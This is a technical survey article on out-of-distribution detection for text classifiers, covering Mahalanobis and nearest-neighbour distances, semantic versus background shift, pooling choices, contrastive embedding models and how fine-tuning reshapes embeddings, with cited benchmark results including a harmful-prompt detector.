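# Training text novelty detectors to respond to new meaning: contrastive losses, class-aware distances and removal of style directions

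## Embedding distances, and the difference between new meaning and new form

A text classifier assigns each piece of writing to one class from a fixed list. A bank might use one to sort customer messages into "lost card", "account balance" and a few dozen other requests. The classifier returns a class from the list for every message, even one that fits none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify inputs for which the classifier's answer should not be used. This is usually done by a second program, the detector, which runs alongside the classifier, gives each input a novelty score and withholds the classifier's answer when the score passes a threshold. A chatbot then typically asks a clarifying question or replies "I don't know" (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023, *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*). Other systems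 pass the message to a person.

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source and classes as the detector's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from that data in class, in domain or style, or in both. A customer's message can therefore be OOD because it asks for something new or because it asks for something familiar in a new way. Either difference can affect the distance between texts, so we cannot tell from the distance alone which one is present.

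### From a text to a decision

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, divide a detector of this type into an encoder and a scoring function. The encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, its embedding. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019 that much of this literature uses, produces 768 numbers per text in its base size. The scoring function then turns the embedding into a single novelty score. In operation:

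1. The encoder embeds all the training texts, and the detector stores the embeddings or a statistical summary of them.
2. A new text arrives and the same encoder embeds it.
3. The scoring function measures how far the new embedding lies from the stored ones.
4. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise the classifier's answer goes out.

The two most widely used distances are nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new embedding to its closest training example. Using the tenth or hundredth closest instead makes the score less sensitive to a single odd example. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the new embedding to the centre of the nearest class, scaled by the spread of the training data, so a step of a given length counts for more in directions where the training embeddings vary less. (The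 formulas are in the later comparison of distances.) *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy et al., 2021) argues for Mahalanobis distance in dialogue systems, where it beat the other methods tested on all three datasets.

Both distances rest on the hypothesis that ID embeddings lie closer to one another than to OOD embeddings, which *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) states explicitly. The threshold is conventionally set so that a large share of ID inputs, usually 95%, passes. Setting it requires no OOD examples, which is a large part of the method's appeal, since nobody can collect in advance everything that customers might ask. But without such examples, the procedure doesn't specify which differences from the training data matter.

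Prompting a large language model is now a serious alternative. On CLINC150, a benchmark of requests to a virtual assistant, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier caught 58.1%. Embedding distance is still used as a component of such systems. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) computes a nearest-neighbour distance on the internal states of current language models to monitor the kind of input coming in.

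### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is one of two numbers used to summarise how well a novelty score separates ID from OOD inputs. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID texts score 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD texts score 2.5 and 4. The OOD text has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

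FPR95 is the percentage of OOD messages that pass as ID when the threshold is set to let 95% of ID messages pass. Lower is better. In a test set of 200 ID messages and 100 OOD messages, the threshold would let 190 ID messages pass. If 24 OOD messages also passed, the FPR95 would be 24%. Some papers call it FAR95, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) do in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

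Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. If 20 of a help desk's 1,000 messages are OOD, the detector in the example catches about 15 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 ordinary ones, so roughly three flags in four are false alarms.

AUROC and FPR95 can also give very different impressions of the same detector. Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per class and fitted the Mahalanobis distance to only 60 embeddings. The AUROC of 85% sounds respectable, but the FPR95 was 75%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of ID requests also let through three in four OOD requests. They also report the reverse error rate, in which a threshold that caught 95% of OOD requests wrongly stopped 38% of ID requests. Papers report both error rates under similar names, so readers have to check which one a table uses before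 comparing it with another.

### Semantic and background features

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, supplied the distinction between new meaning and new form that later work on text has largely adopted. They split the representation of an input *x* into semantic features *s* and background features *b*. Background features have the same distribution whatever the label *y*:

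p(b | y) = p(b)

Semantic features have a distribution that changes with the label:

p(s | y) ≠ p(s)

Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of *s*. In practice, it means that the input belongs to none of the training classes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in *b* while the classes stay the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews might be applied to GoodReads book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie".

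In an invented example of how the two shifts combine, a bank trained its help desk system on politely typed messages. The system's classes include "block a lost card" but not "add a family member to a card".

| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Known request** | "Hello, I have lost my card. Please block it." (ID) | "card gone, prob in the cab, kill it asap" |
| **Unknown request** | "Hello, I would like to add my daughter to my card, please." (semantic shift) | "can u stick my kid on my card thx" (both shifts) |

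A detector that responds to new meaning flags the bottom row, while one that responds to new form flags the right-hand column. The second detector stops a customer whose request the bank could have handled and lets the polite but unsupported request through to the wrong department. Both detectors flag the bottom-right message, so they will get the same score on a benchmark that pairs ID messages only with messages from that corner. Many benchmarks do roughly this by taking their ID and OOD texts from unrelated datasets.

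Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, used the same design with images. Their ID data were photographs of half the classes in a large collection. The other three cells held photographs of the remaining classes, sketches of the known classes, and sketches of the remaining classes. Sketches of new classes, which combined both shifts, were the easiest to detect, and photographs of new classes were the hardest.

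Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested a close real counterpart to the help desk in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* They took the 15 types of banking request in CLINC, kept ten as known, and treated the other five, which resembled some of those ten, as unknown. For instance, "when is my bill due" became unknown, while "how much is my bill" stayed known. With five training examples per class, RoBERTa detected 97% of off-topic requests but only 78% of the unknown banking ones. They scored requests by the classifier's confidence rather than by distance, so these percentages do not carry over directly to distance-based detectors. Most of the confusable pairs stayed confused even when they masked the five words each pair shared most often, which suggests that shared vocabulary was not the main cause.

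The split between semantic and background features is an idealisation. Arora and colleagues assume that the two kinds of feature do not overlap and are independent, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. At a real bank, people reporting a stolen card may type in a hurry, and their typing errors would then carry some information about the label and count as both semantic and background features. Semantic and background shifts also occur together in practice, so Arora and colleagues classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent shift.

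### The label set decides what counts as semantic

The definition counts a feature as semantic if it helps to predict the label, without reference to meaning, so the choice of labels determines which features are semantic. For a sentiment classifier, a move from film reviews to painting reviews is background shift, because a painting review is still positive or negative. For a classifier that sorts reviews by art form, the same move introduces a new class. For a classifier that separates formal letters from casual ones, style is the semantic feature and the letter's subject is background.

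Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, make this dependence explicit by defining an instance as semantically shifted when it does not belong to the training label set. This definition still leaves some cases open to dispute. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine an image classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". Because dogs are the only animals in its training data, it may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then belong to a new class according to the label names, but would be an unusual member of a known class according to the learned boundary.

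Training on labels pushes a model toward the features that predict them, and Arora and colleagues show why in a few lines. By Bayes' rule, and with the two feature sets independent,

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y)

The middle term is the same for every label, because p(b | y) = p(b). It therefore drops out:

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

An ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on background features. In a simulation with two artificial classes, the confidence score got no better at detecting a shift in those features, however large the shift was.

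The pattern also held for real text. In 2021 Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of GPT-2, which measures how poorly the model predicts the whole text, including both content and style. When the OOD texts were news stories from classes absent in training, confidence reached an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. When the classifier had trained on short film reviews and the OOD texts were Yelp reviews of businesses, confidence reached 57.5% and perplexity 98.7%. Neither score is an embedding distance, but in 2023 Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between distances in fine-tuned and untuned encoders.

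Features that predict the label can still have little to do with meaning. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In its training data, when two sentences share many words, the second tends to follow from the first. HANS is a test set of pairs with high word overlap in which the second does not follow. The fine-tuned classifier gave wrong answers on these pairs with high confidence, and its confidence detected them with an AUROC of only 55%. It had learned to predict the label from word overlap, and a detector built on it relies on the same cue.

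Training on labels can also discard an obvious difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier didn't need to learn what separates cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so the two animals overlapped in the embedding, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. They conclude that being far away in a classifier's feature space is not the same as being out of distribution, and that no choice of distance can recover information the features lack. The experiment used images, but the argument depends only on how classifiers are trained, so it should hold for text too. A bank has the same problem if its labels never required the system to distinguish adding a cardholder from replacing a card.

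### Which shift should set off the detector

Background shift can be let through because the text still belongs to one of the classes the classifier knows. For this reason, Lang and colleagues treat new classes as the target of detection and leave changes of domain and style to methods that help a classifier generalise. The accuracy figures in Arora and colleagues partly support this view. A classifier trained on short film reviews scored 93.8% on its own test data and 94.4% on Yelp reviews, so rejecting the Yelp reviews would not have improved its accuracy.

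Models transferred poorly between other pairs of datasets in the same table. A model trained on one inference dataset, SNLI, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on another, RTE. More recent work also shows uneven transfer, even between the same two datasets when the direction is reversed. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained models to label the moral content of posts. Moving from Twitter to Reddit reduced the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and wrong labels, by 14.9%, while moving from Reddit to Twitter reduced it by 1.5%. Chen and colleagues argue from such drops that rejecting known classes in a new form is a sensible conservative policy where wrong answers have serious consequences.

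Small losses in accuracy can also matter. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Typing errors and similar noise lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. But the system could decline to answer, and it came with a guarantee of 95% accuracy on the questions it did answer. The loss fell on those questions and took their accuracy below 95%.

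*TrustLoRA* (2025) proposes to accept inputs from known classes that the classifier gets right and to abstain on everything else, whatever kind of shift causes the error. This is surely closer to what many users want, but distance is a doubtful way to predict errors. Saeed and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their error-prediction score because being far from the reference data predicted errors under some shifts but not others. Some new material was easy, and some questions close to the training data drew confident wrong answers. Yang and colleagues note that studies of image classifiers that directly tested how well detectors accept only correctly classified inputs found no modern detector that beat the classifier's own top probability.

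The choice depends on what the flag is for. A bank that wants to learn which unavailable services its customers ask for needs the detector to flag the bottom row of the table, and flagged slangy reports of lost cards are a nuisance. If the bank has just opened a voice channel, it may want the right-hand column flagged too, at least until someone has labelled a few hundred transcripts and checked how well the classifier handles them.

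## Choosing an encoder before any fine-tuning

The simplest detector uses a pretrained encoder with no further training on the ID data. Whether it reacts to new requests or to new wording depends on what the encoder learned in pretraining and on how the detector condenses a whole text into one vector. The condensing method is easy to change and matters a good deal.

### What an untuned encoder stores

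RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT learned by predicting hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text. Anything that narrows down the hidden word helps, including the topic, the order of the surrounding words, and whether the text is a tweet or an encyclopedia entry. This training did not use the bank's list of request types, so an untuned encoder won't necessarily place "please block my card" far from "please add my daughter to my card", which has the same topic and tone and is roughly as long.

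Researchers check what an embedding contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the embedding alone. In 2023 Chen and colleagues probed RoBERTa for sentence length and for whether neighbouring words had been swapped. As they fine-tuned the model on film reviews, both properties became harder to predict, so the untuned model held more information about each.

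Texts from one source tend to share many such properties, so their embeddings cluster. SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, averages 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) per text, while the IMDB film reviews average 230. With SST-2 as ID data, Mahalanobis distance on untuned RoBERTa let through only 0.01% of the IMDB reviews. But when the ID and OOD texts were different classes from one news collection, it let through 90% of the OOD texts, compared with 95% for random guessing.

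Other pairs of datasets gave less extreme results. Tweets and Wikipedia comments, both labelled for toxicity, were harder to tell apart, with an FPR95 of 44% or 74% depending on which served as ID data. For unseen classes in ROSTD, a set of requests to a dialogue system, the FPR95 was 31%. An untuned encoder can evidently detect some new classes, perhaps those with a lot of new vocabulary.

### Turning many vectors into one

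RoBERTa-base produces a vector for every token at each of its 12 layers, and pooling reduces these to a single embedding. Classifiers usually use the first-token embedding, which is the last-layer vector of a special marker at the start of the text. The alternatives are to average over all tokens, to average over both tokens and several layers, or to weight the tokens with a learned attention mechanism.

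In 2023 Chen and colleagues compared three of these options on untuned RoBERTa-base, with Mahalanobis distance throughout. The figures are FPR95, averaged over four pairs of datasets for each kind of shift:

| Summary vector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 29.90% | 70.68% |
| Average over tokens, last layer | 36.14% | 56.41% |
| Average over tokens, first and last layers | 36.00% | 47.54% |

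Averaging over the first and last layers cut FPR95 on semantic shift by 23 points, to 47.54%, but raised it on background shift by six points. Fine-tuning on labels, with the first-token embedding, brought the semantic figure down to 33.89%, so pooling alone achieved nearly two-thirds of that improvement. Pooling can therefore redirect the detector partly toward meaning without training the encoder on labels. The detector may still use labels, because the paper's Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest class centre. With pooling alone, it still misses almost half of the unknown-class texts.

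One likely reason for the gain is that RoBERTa's pretraining did not train the first-token vector to summarise the text. An average includes the vectors of all the words, and a new request usually contains some new words. BERT's pretraining did train the first-token vector, using it to judge whether one sentence followed another. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* that this is why single-layer features from BERT generally worked better than RoBERTa's in their tests.

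Xu and colleagues tested every layer without using class labels. They fed each layer's vectors to a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID data. When the ID texts were film reviews and the OOD texts came from other datasets, the top layer worked best, with an AUROC of 92.7% for BERT. But on the unseen requests in CLINC150, averaged tokens from RoBERTa's top layer reached only 51.6%, barely better than guessing. The best averaged layer was the second from the bottom, at 59.9%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' later finding that including the first layer helps.

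No single layer was best on both datasets, so Xu and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis distance at every layer and gave the 12 distances to the one-class machine. RoBERTa's AUROC on unseen requests rose from 59.9% to 78.6%. The single-layer detector had used raw vectors, so this comparison changed both the number of layers and the use of Mahalanobis distance. Averaging all the layers into one vector gave 57.1%, and 12 ordinary Euclidean distances gave 56.9%. The gain therefore depended on scaling each direction by its spread, but it is unclear how much the additional layers contributed.

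The errors show how detectors can miss new meaning when the wording is familiar. Many CLINC150 training requests begin "can you tell me how to", and the single-layer BERT detector accepted a request with that opening about solving algebraic equations. The 12-distance version correctly rejected it. Both versions accepted a question about the best oil for chicken, probably because the training data included requests for chicken recipes.

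A practitioner without labels can improve detection somewhat by training the encoder on unlabelled text. Xu and colleagues continued training RoBERTa to guess masked words in the ID requests, then trained it to separate those requests from sentences in books and Wikipedia. Together with the 12 distances, this raised the AUROC on unseen requests to 84.4%.

### Pooling has the opposite effect after fine-tuning

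Averaging can improve detection of background shift much more than detection of new meaning. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) averaged all tokens at all 12 layers of a RoBERTa that they had already fine-tuned. On background shift, with SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. It rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% for unseen news categories, and from 97.6% to 97.9% for CLINC150's out-of-scope requests.

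Their probes suggest why. A small classifier identified sentence length from the fine-tuned model's first-token embedding 49% of the time, and from the average over all layers 91% of the time. Its accuracy on swapped words rose from 75% to 88%. Fine-tuning had arranged the last layer around the labels, and averaging restored information about form from other layers. In an untuned encoder, the first-token embedding already separates sources well but classes poorly, so averaging has more to add about meaning. A pooling method chosen on an untuned encoder may therefore be the wrong one after fine-tuning, and vice versa.

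### Attention over tokens

Averaging can also erase a difference that is clear in the individual tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

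AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If z₁, z₂, … are the token vectors and *w* is a learned query vector, the weight of token *s* is

aₛ = exp(β zₛ·w) / Σₜ exp(β zₜ·w)

Tokens that point in the direction of *w* get more weight, and β sets how much more. At β = 0, all tokens count equally. The detector learns many such queries *w* from ID texts. For each query, it compares the weighted average of the new text with the weighted average over the training corpus, both measured along *w*. The novelty score is the sum of the squared differences.

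Hofmann and colleagues tested this mainly on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles. Mean FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best method that used plain averages and 39.69% for Mahalanobis distance. Setting β alone to 0 raised it to 58.64%, so the weighting clearly matters, but that figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance also uses plain averages and did much better.

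These tests do not isolate new meaning, because the OOD texts all came from other sources: CNN and the Daily Mail, 38 other news publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The largest drop in FPR95, from 74.20% to 12.88%, came on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the detector had to tell one publisher's news from another's. Someone who wants a detector to ignore changes of source might consider that a worse result. Hofmann and colleagues also used general web text as sample outliers when choosing settings such as β, which may have favoured settings that detect changes of source well.

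They ran one experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model with no task-specific training. The ID data were the model's pretraining corpus, and the OOD texts included company reports, clinical notes and tweets. Their method lowered FPR95 to 55.81%, from 76.09% with Mahalanobis distance. The benefit extends to untuned models, but here too the ID and OOD texts came from different sources.

### Embedding models trained on pairs of texts

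Practitioners today would more likely start from a general-purpose embedding model, built for search and for comparing texts, than from plain RoBERTa. Developers train these models on pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article. The usual contrastive loss takes a batch of pairs and asks the model to match each text *qᵢ* with its partner *dᵢ* among all the partners in the batch:

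loss = −log [ exp(sim(qᵢ, dᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(qᵢ, dⱼ)/τ) ]

Here *sim* is the similarity of two embeddings, and τ sets how sharply the loss penalises non-matching texts with similar embeddings. The training needs no class labels and rewards the model for encoding what a text is about, which seems to be what a detector of new meaning needs.

The difficulty is what happens to source. Suppose a batch mixes recipes, court rulings and film reviews. The partner of a recipe question is nearly always another piece of cookery text, so the model can rule out most wrong answers by recognising the source. The loss then pushes sources apart. To prevent this shortcut, some developers fill each batch from a single source. Every text in the batch now shares whatever marks that source, and if those shared features add the same amount *c* to every similarity, both the top and the bottom of the fraction are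 multiplied by exp(c/τ). The amount cancels. The model gains nothing by separating sources, but it never compares texts from different sources either, so whatever separation pretraining left can survive. (Many models scale every embedding to length one, which creates some pressure to shrink the shared part, because it takes up room that could distinguish the texts in the batch.)

Some early models of this general kind did well without fine-tuning. In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues tested Sentence-BERT, which was trained on sentence pairs from natural language inference. Its average FPR95 over four ID datasets was 11.5%, compared with 17.4% for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on each dataset's labels. Unsupervised SimCSE, an early contrastive model, did worse, averaging 28.6% and ranging from 0% on newsgroup posts to 62.7% on short questions. All the OOD texts came from other tasks, so these scores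 reflect differences in form as well as meaning.

### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector built on current embedding models. It treats safe prompts to a language model as ID and harmful ones as OOD. T3 embeds each prompt with three untuned models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-large-v2) and computes four features from each embedding. Two features describe whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhoods of stored safe prompts, and within how many. The other two count the safe prompts inside a neighbourhood around the prompt itself, sized by its nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. A density model fitted to safe data turns the 12 features into a score.

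On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, T3 reached an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The paper's "FPR95" is the reverse error rate, the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged. This was 2.0% for T3 and 90.0% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

Much of this advantage comes from the features that use other test prompts. Removing them raised the false-alarm rate on the benchmarks in the ablation from about 1–2% to 20–35%. Harmful prompts from one benchmark resemble one another, so their neighbourhoods are small and contain few safe prompts. A live system that receives prompts one at a time would need a pool of recent traffic to compute these features, and its results would depend on what was in the pool.

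In most of the tests, the harmful texts also differ from the safe ones in source as well as meaning. The safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, while many of the harmful texts are social media posts. T3's AUROC was nearly constant over harmful prompts in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm looks alike in every language. But they describe the safe training data as English, so a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would also do well on the other 13 languages. Ruling this out would require testing harmless prompts in those languages.

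Scores drop sharply on some benchmarks where harmful requests look like ordinary instructions. On BeaverTails, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 22.1%. This means that when a harmful prompt was paired with a new safe prompt, the harmful one was closer to the stored safe prompts nearly four times out of five. T3 reached an AUROC of 60.8% or 72.8%, depending on the density model.

OR-Bench comes closer to isolating meaning, because its harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones and both sets come from the same benchmark. T3 reached 93.4% on it, while the best older distance-based method reached 79.0%. This is the most encouraging result for modern embeddings, although it again relies on comparisons within the test set. Ganguly and colleagues also tested HH-RLHF, using preferred chatbot replies as ID and rejected ones as OOD, and every method scored about 50%. The two kinds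 of reply sometimes differed by a single word, and the preferred ones also contained plenty of toxic text, so the rejected replies probably had no new meaning to detect.

Neither 2026 paper holds out classes from a single labelled collection of texts. Hofmann and colleagues do this only with sound recordings of machines. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 pooling comparison on current embedding models either. The direct evidence on how untuned encoders handle unseen classes therefore still comes mainly from BERT and RoBERTa.

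There is little reason to pick the largest model available. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that untuned RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base on both kinds of shift. On semantic shift, its FPR95 was 84%, compared with 71% for RoBERTa-base. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 with embedding models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC on OffensEval was 89% and 90%, about ten points lower than with the three smaller models.

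## Fine-tuning the encoder on class labels

Most organisations that want a novelty detector already have a classifier, usually built by fine-tuning. This means adding an output layer with one score per class to a pretrained encoder and training the whole network to predict the labels. A detector can reuse the network's embeddings without further training. These differ greatly from the untuned embeddings because cross-entropy, the standard training loss, rearranges them around the list of classes. A contrastive loss is worth adding only if it improves on a detector that uses these embeddings.

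### How cross-entropy moves an embedding

Suppose the output layer holds one vector wₖ for each class *k*. For a text with embedding *h*, the classifier's probability for class *k* is

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If w⁺ is that class's vector, the loss falls fastest when the embedding moves in the direction

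w⁺ − Σₖ p(k | h) wₖ

Fine-tuning on class labels pushes a message's embedding towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the average of all the class vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. For example, if the classifier rates a message about a lost card 60% "lost card" and 40% "replace card", the push is 0.4 × (w_lost − w_replace), where w_lost and w_replace are the two class vectors. This moves the message in the direction that distinguishes the two requests. The push fades as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%.

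The loss pushes each embedding along a combination of differences between class vectors, and with *C* classes these differences span at most *C* − 1 directions. In RoBERTa-base's 768-dimensional embedding space, a two-class sentiment task uses one direction and a 20-topic task uses 19. The loss does not train the encoder to preserve anything in the other directions, but it does favor suppressing differences in style or length that would scatter texts of one class along the directions in use.

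Fine-tuning the encoder on the bank's request types makes an unknown banking request easier to detect and a film review harder to detect. Before training, the bank's messages form one cluster, which includes the unknown request "please add my daughter to my card". Training splits this cluster into one per request type. The daughter message fits none of them, so it tends to land between the nearest few, where a distance measure can detect it. A film review starts far from the bank's cluster, but the trained encoder represents it mainly by its resemblance to the bank's request types, so it too may land between the clusters.

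Two papers from 2021 confirm that fine-tuning BERT moves the clusters for different labels apart. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked the centre of each label's cluster during training and found that the labels moved away from one another. The distances can change a lot even when accuracy improves only a little. In *DirectProbe* (2021), on the task of classifying the role a preposition plays in a sentence, fine-tuning raised the smallest distance between clusters from 0.78 to 4.23, while the best classifier's accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 81.6%.

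### Nine pairs of datasets

Uppaal and colleagues tested both halves of this account in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with three objectives:

- cross-entropy alone
- task-adaptive pretraining, which continues the hidden-word training on the ID texts for three epochs before switching to cross-entropy
- cross-entropy combined with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together relative to the rest of the batch

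They compared each tuned encoder with the untuned one, using the first-token embedding and both Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. These are the FPR95 figures for the untuned encoder and for cross-entropy:

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Nearest neighbour, untuned | Nearest neighbour, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (film review extracts) | 0.0% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
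| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (inference pairs) | 0.0% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (inference pairs) | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory (HuffPost news) | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 (out-of-scope requests) | 0.0% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
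| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| NewsCategory, known classes | NewsCategory, unseen classes | 93.9% | 46.7% | 84.5% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning made a nearly perfect detector worse on the seven pairs with 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to 20 discussion groups. Few of these OOD texts would fit any of the 20 topics, though some news stories on politics or religion might, so most of the extra acceptances after fine-tuning are real errors.

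The increase from 0.4% to 61.8% on film reviews is less clearly a failure, because this pair tests background shift. A practitioner who wants to flag only new meaning would prefer a detector that doesn't reject SST-2.

The last pair is the direct test of new meaning because its known and unseen classes come from the same news source. Fine-tuning halved the error, but the detector still accepted nearly half of the unseen-class texts. Near-duplicate labels do not explain this, since Uppaal and colleagues kept similar categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split, and the unseen classes included sports, travel and education.

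The untuned baseline on this pair could also have been stronger. It used the first-token embedding, which did worst on semantic shift in Chen and colleagues' pooling comparison. Changing only the distance, from Mahalanobis to nearest neighbour, raised the untuned AUROC from 55.0% to 81.6%. Fine-tuning added about 11 points with nearest neighbour, compared with about 33 with Mahalanobis.

The same pair cannot show whether the contrastive loss helped. In the main results table of Uppaal and colleagues, the cross-entropy and supervised contrastive rows agree in all eight numbers. This looks like a copying error, and it remains in the published version. In a separate record of results by epoch, the Mahalanobis FPR95 after ten epochs is 47.9% with cross-entropy and 46.5% with the contrastive loss. Only the contrastive run in that record matches the duplicated nearest-neighbour figures. A gap of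 1.4 points between single training runs is too small to favour either loss.

On the other pairs, fine-tuning at all mattered more than the choice of objective. With RTE as OOD data, the Mahalanobis FPR95 was 28.5% with cross-entropy, 35.2% with task-adaptive pretraining and 24.8% with the contrastive loss. With IMDB and SST-2, the contrastive loss gave the worst FPR95, at 80.0%.

Most of these results come from one run each. For two of the pairs, the paper also reports averages over three runs, but these match the single-run figures to the third decimal in every cell. Either the main table already contains averages for those pairs or one table was copied from the other, so the averages are little help in judging how much results vary between runs.

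### The clusters in degrees

Uppaal and colleagues measured the geometry with three angles. Dispersion is the average angle between class centres. Compactness is the average angle between a text and its own class centre, so a smaller value means a tighter class. ID-OOD separability is how much further, on average, an OOD text lies from its nearest class centre than an ID text does.

In the untuned encoder, the centres of the 20 newsgroups were only 1.5° apart, while texts lay 4.3° from their own centre, so the classes overlapped almost completely. Ten epochs of cross-entropy training widened each class, leaving texts 14.3° from their centre, but increased the distance between centres much more, to 92.2°.

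The 92.2° is close to the maximum. Suppose *C* centres are vectors of length one that point in directions as evenly spread as possible, so that they sum to zero. If φ is the angle between any two, the squared length of the sum is

0 = C + C(C − 1) cos φ, so cos φ = −1/(C − 1)

φ is 93° for 20 classes and 180° for two. Theorists call the end state of this process neural collapse. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) describes it as a late phase of cross-entropy training in which class averages settle into a regular arrangement aligned with the classifier's weights, and the classifier simply picks the class with the nearest average. After ten epochs, the centres of the two-class IMDB model were 130° apart, still well short of 180°.

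Separability rose where fine-tuning helped. For the unseen news classes, it was 0.1° in the untuned encoder, about 12° after one epoch of cross-entropy and 22° after ten. But higher separability does not always mean better detection. On IMDB and SST-2, separability also rose between the first and tenth epochs, from 8.4° to 15.8°, while the Mahalanobis FPR95 worsened from 25.4% to 61.8%. Separability is an average, so it can grow when some OOD texts move far from the clusters, even as others move into them. Mahalanobis distance also does not measure angles.

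### When to stop training

The results by epoch show when the gains and losses arrive. These are FPR95 figures for cross-entropy, with the untuned encoder as epoch 0:

| Test | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and RTE, Mahalanobis | 0.0% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 28.5% |
| IMDB and SST-2, Mahalanobis | 0.4% | 25.4% | 34.4% | 61.8% |
| Unseen news classes, Mahalanobis | 93.9% | 62.6% | 54.7% | 47.9% |
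| Unseen news classes, nearest neighbour | 84.5% | 48.1% | 44.6% | 48.9% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which ends training before the classifier has fully fitted the data, as a compromise between accuracy and detection. The case is strongest for IMDB, where the last nine of ten epochs raised accuracy only from 93.8% to 93.9% but more than doubled the error on SST-2. In January 2023, Chen and colleagues had independently found the same pattern, with detection of background shift declining as accuracy rose.

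Stopping fine-tuning early is a poor trade-off for 20 Newsgroups. Most of the harm to novelty detection came in the first epoch, and stopping after that epoch would lower FPR95 on RTE by six points but reduce accuracy by seven.

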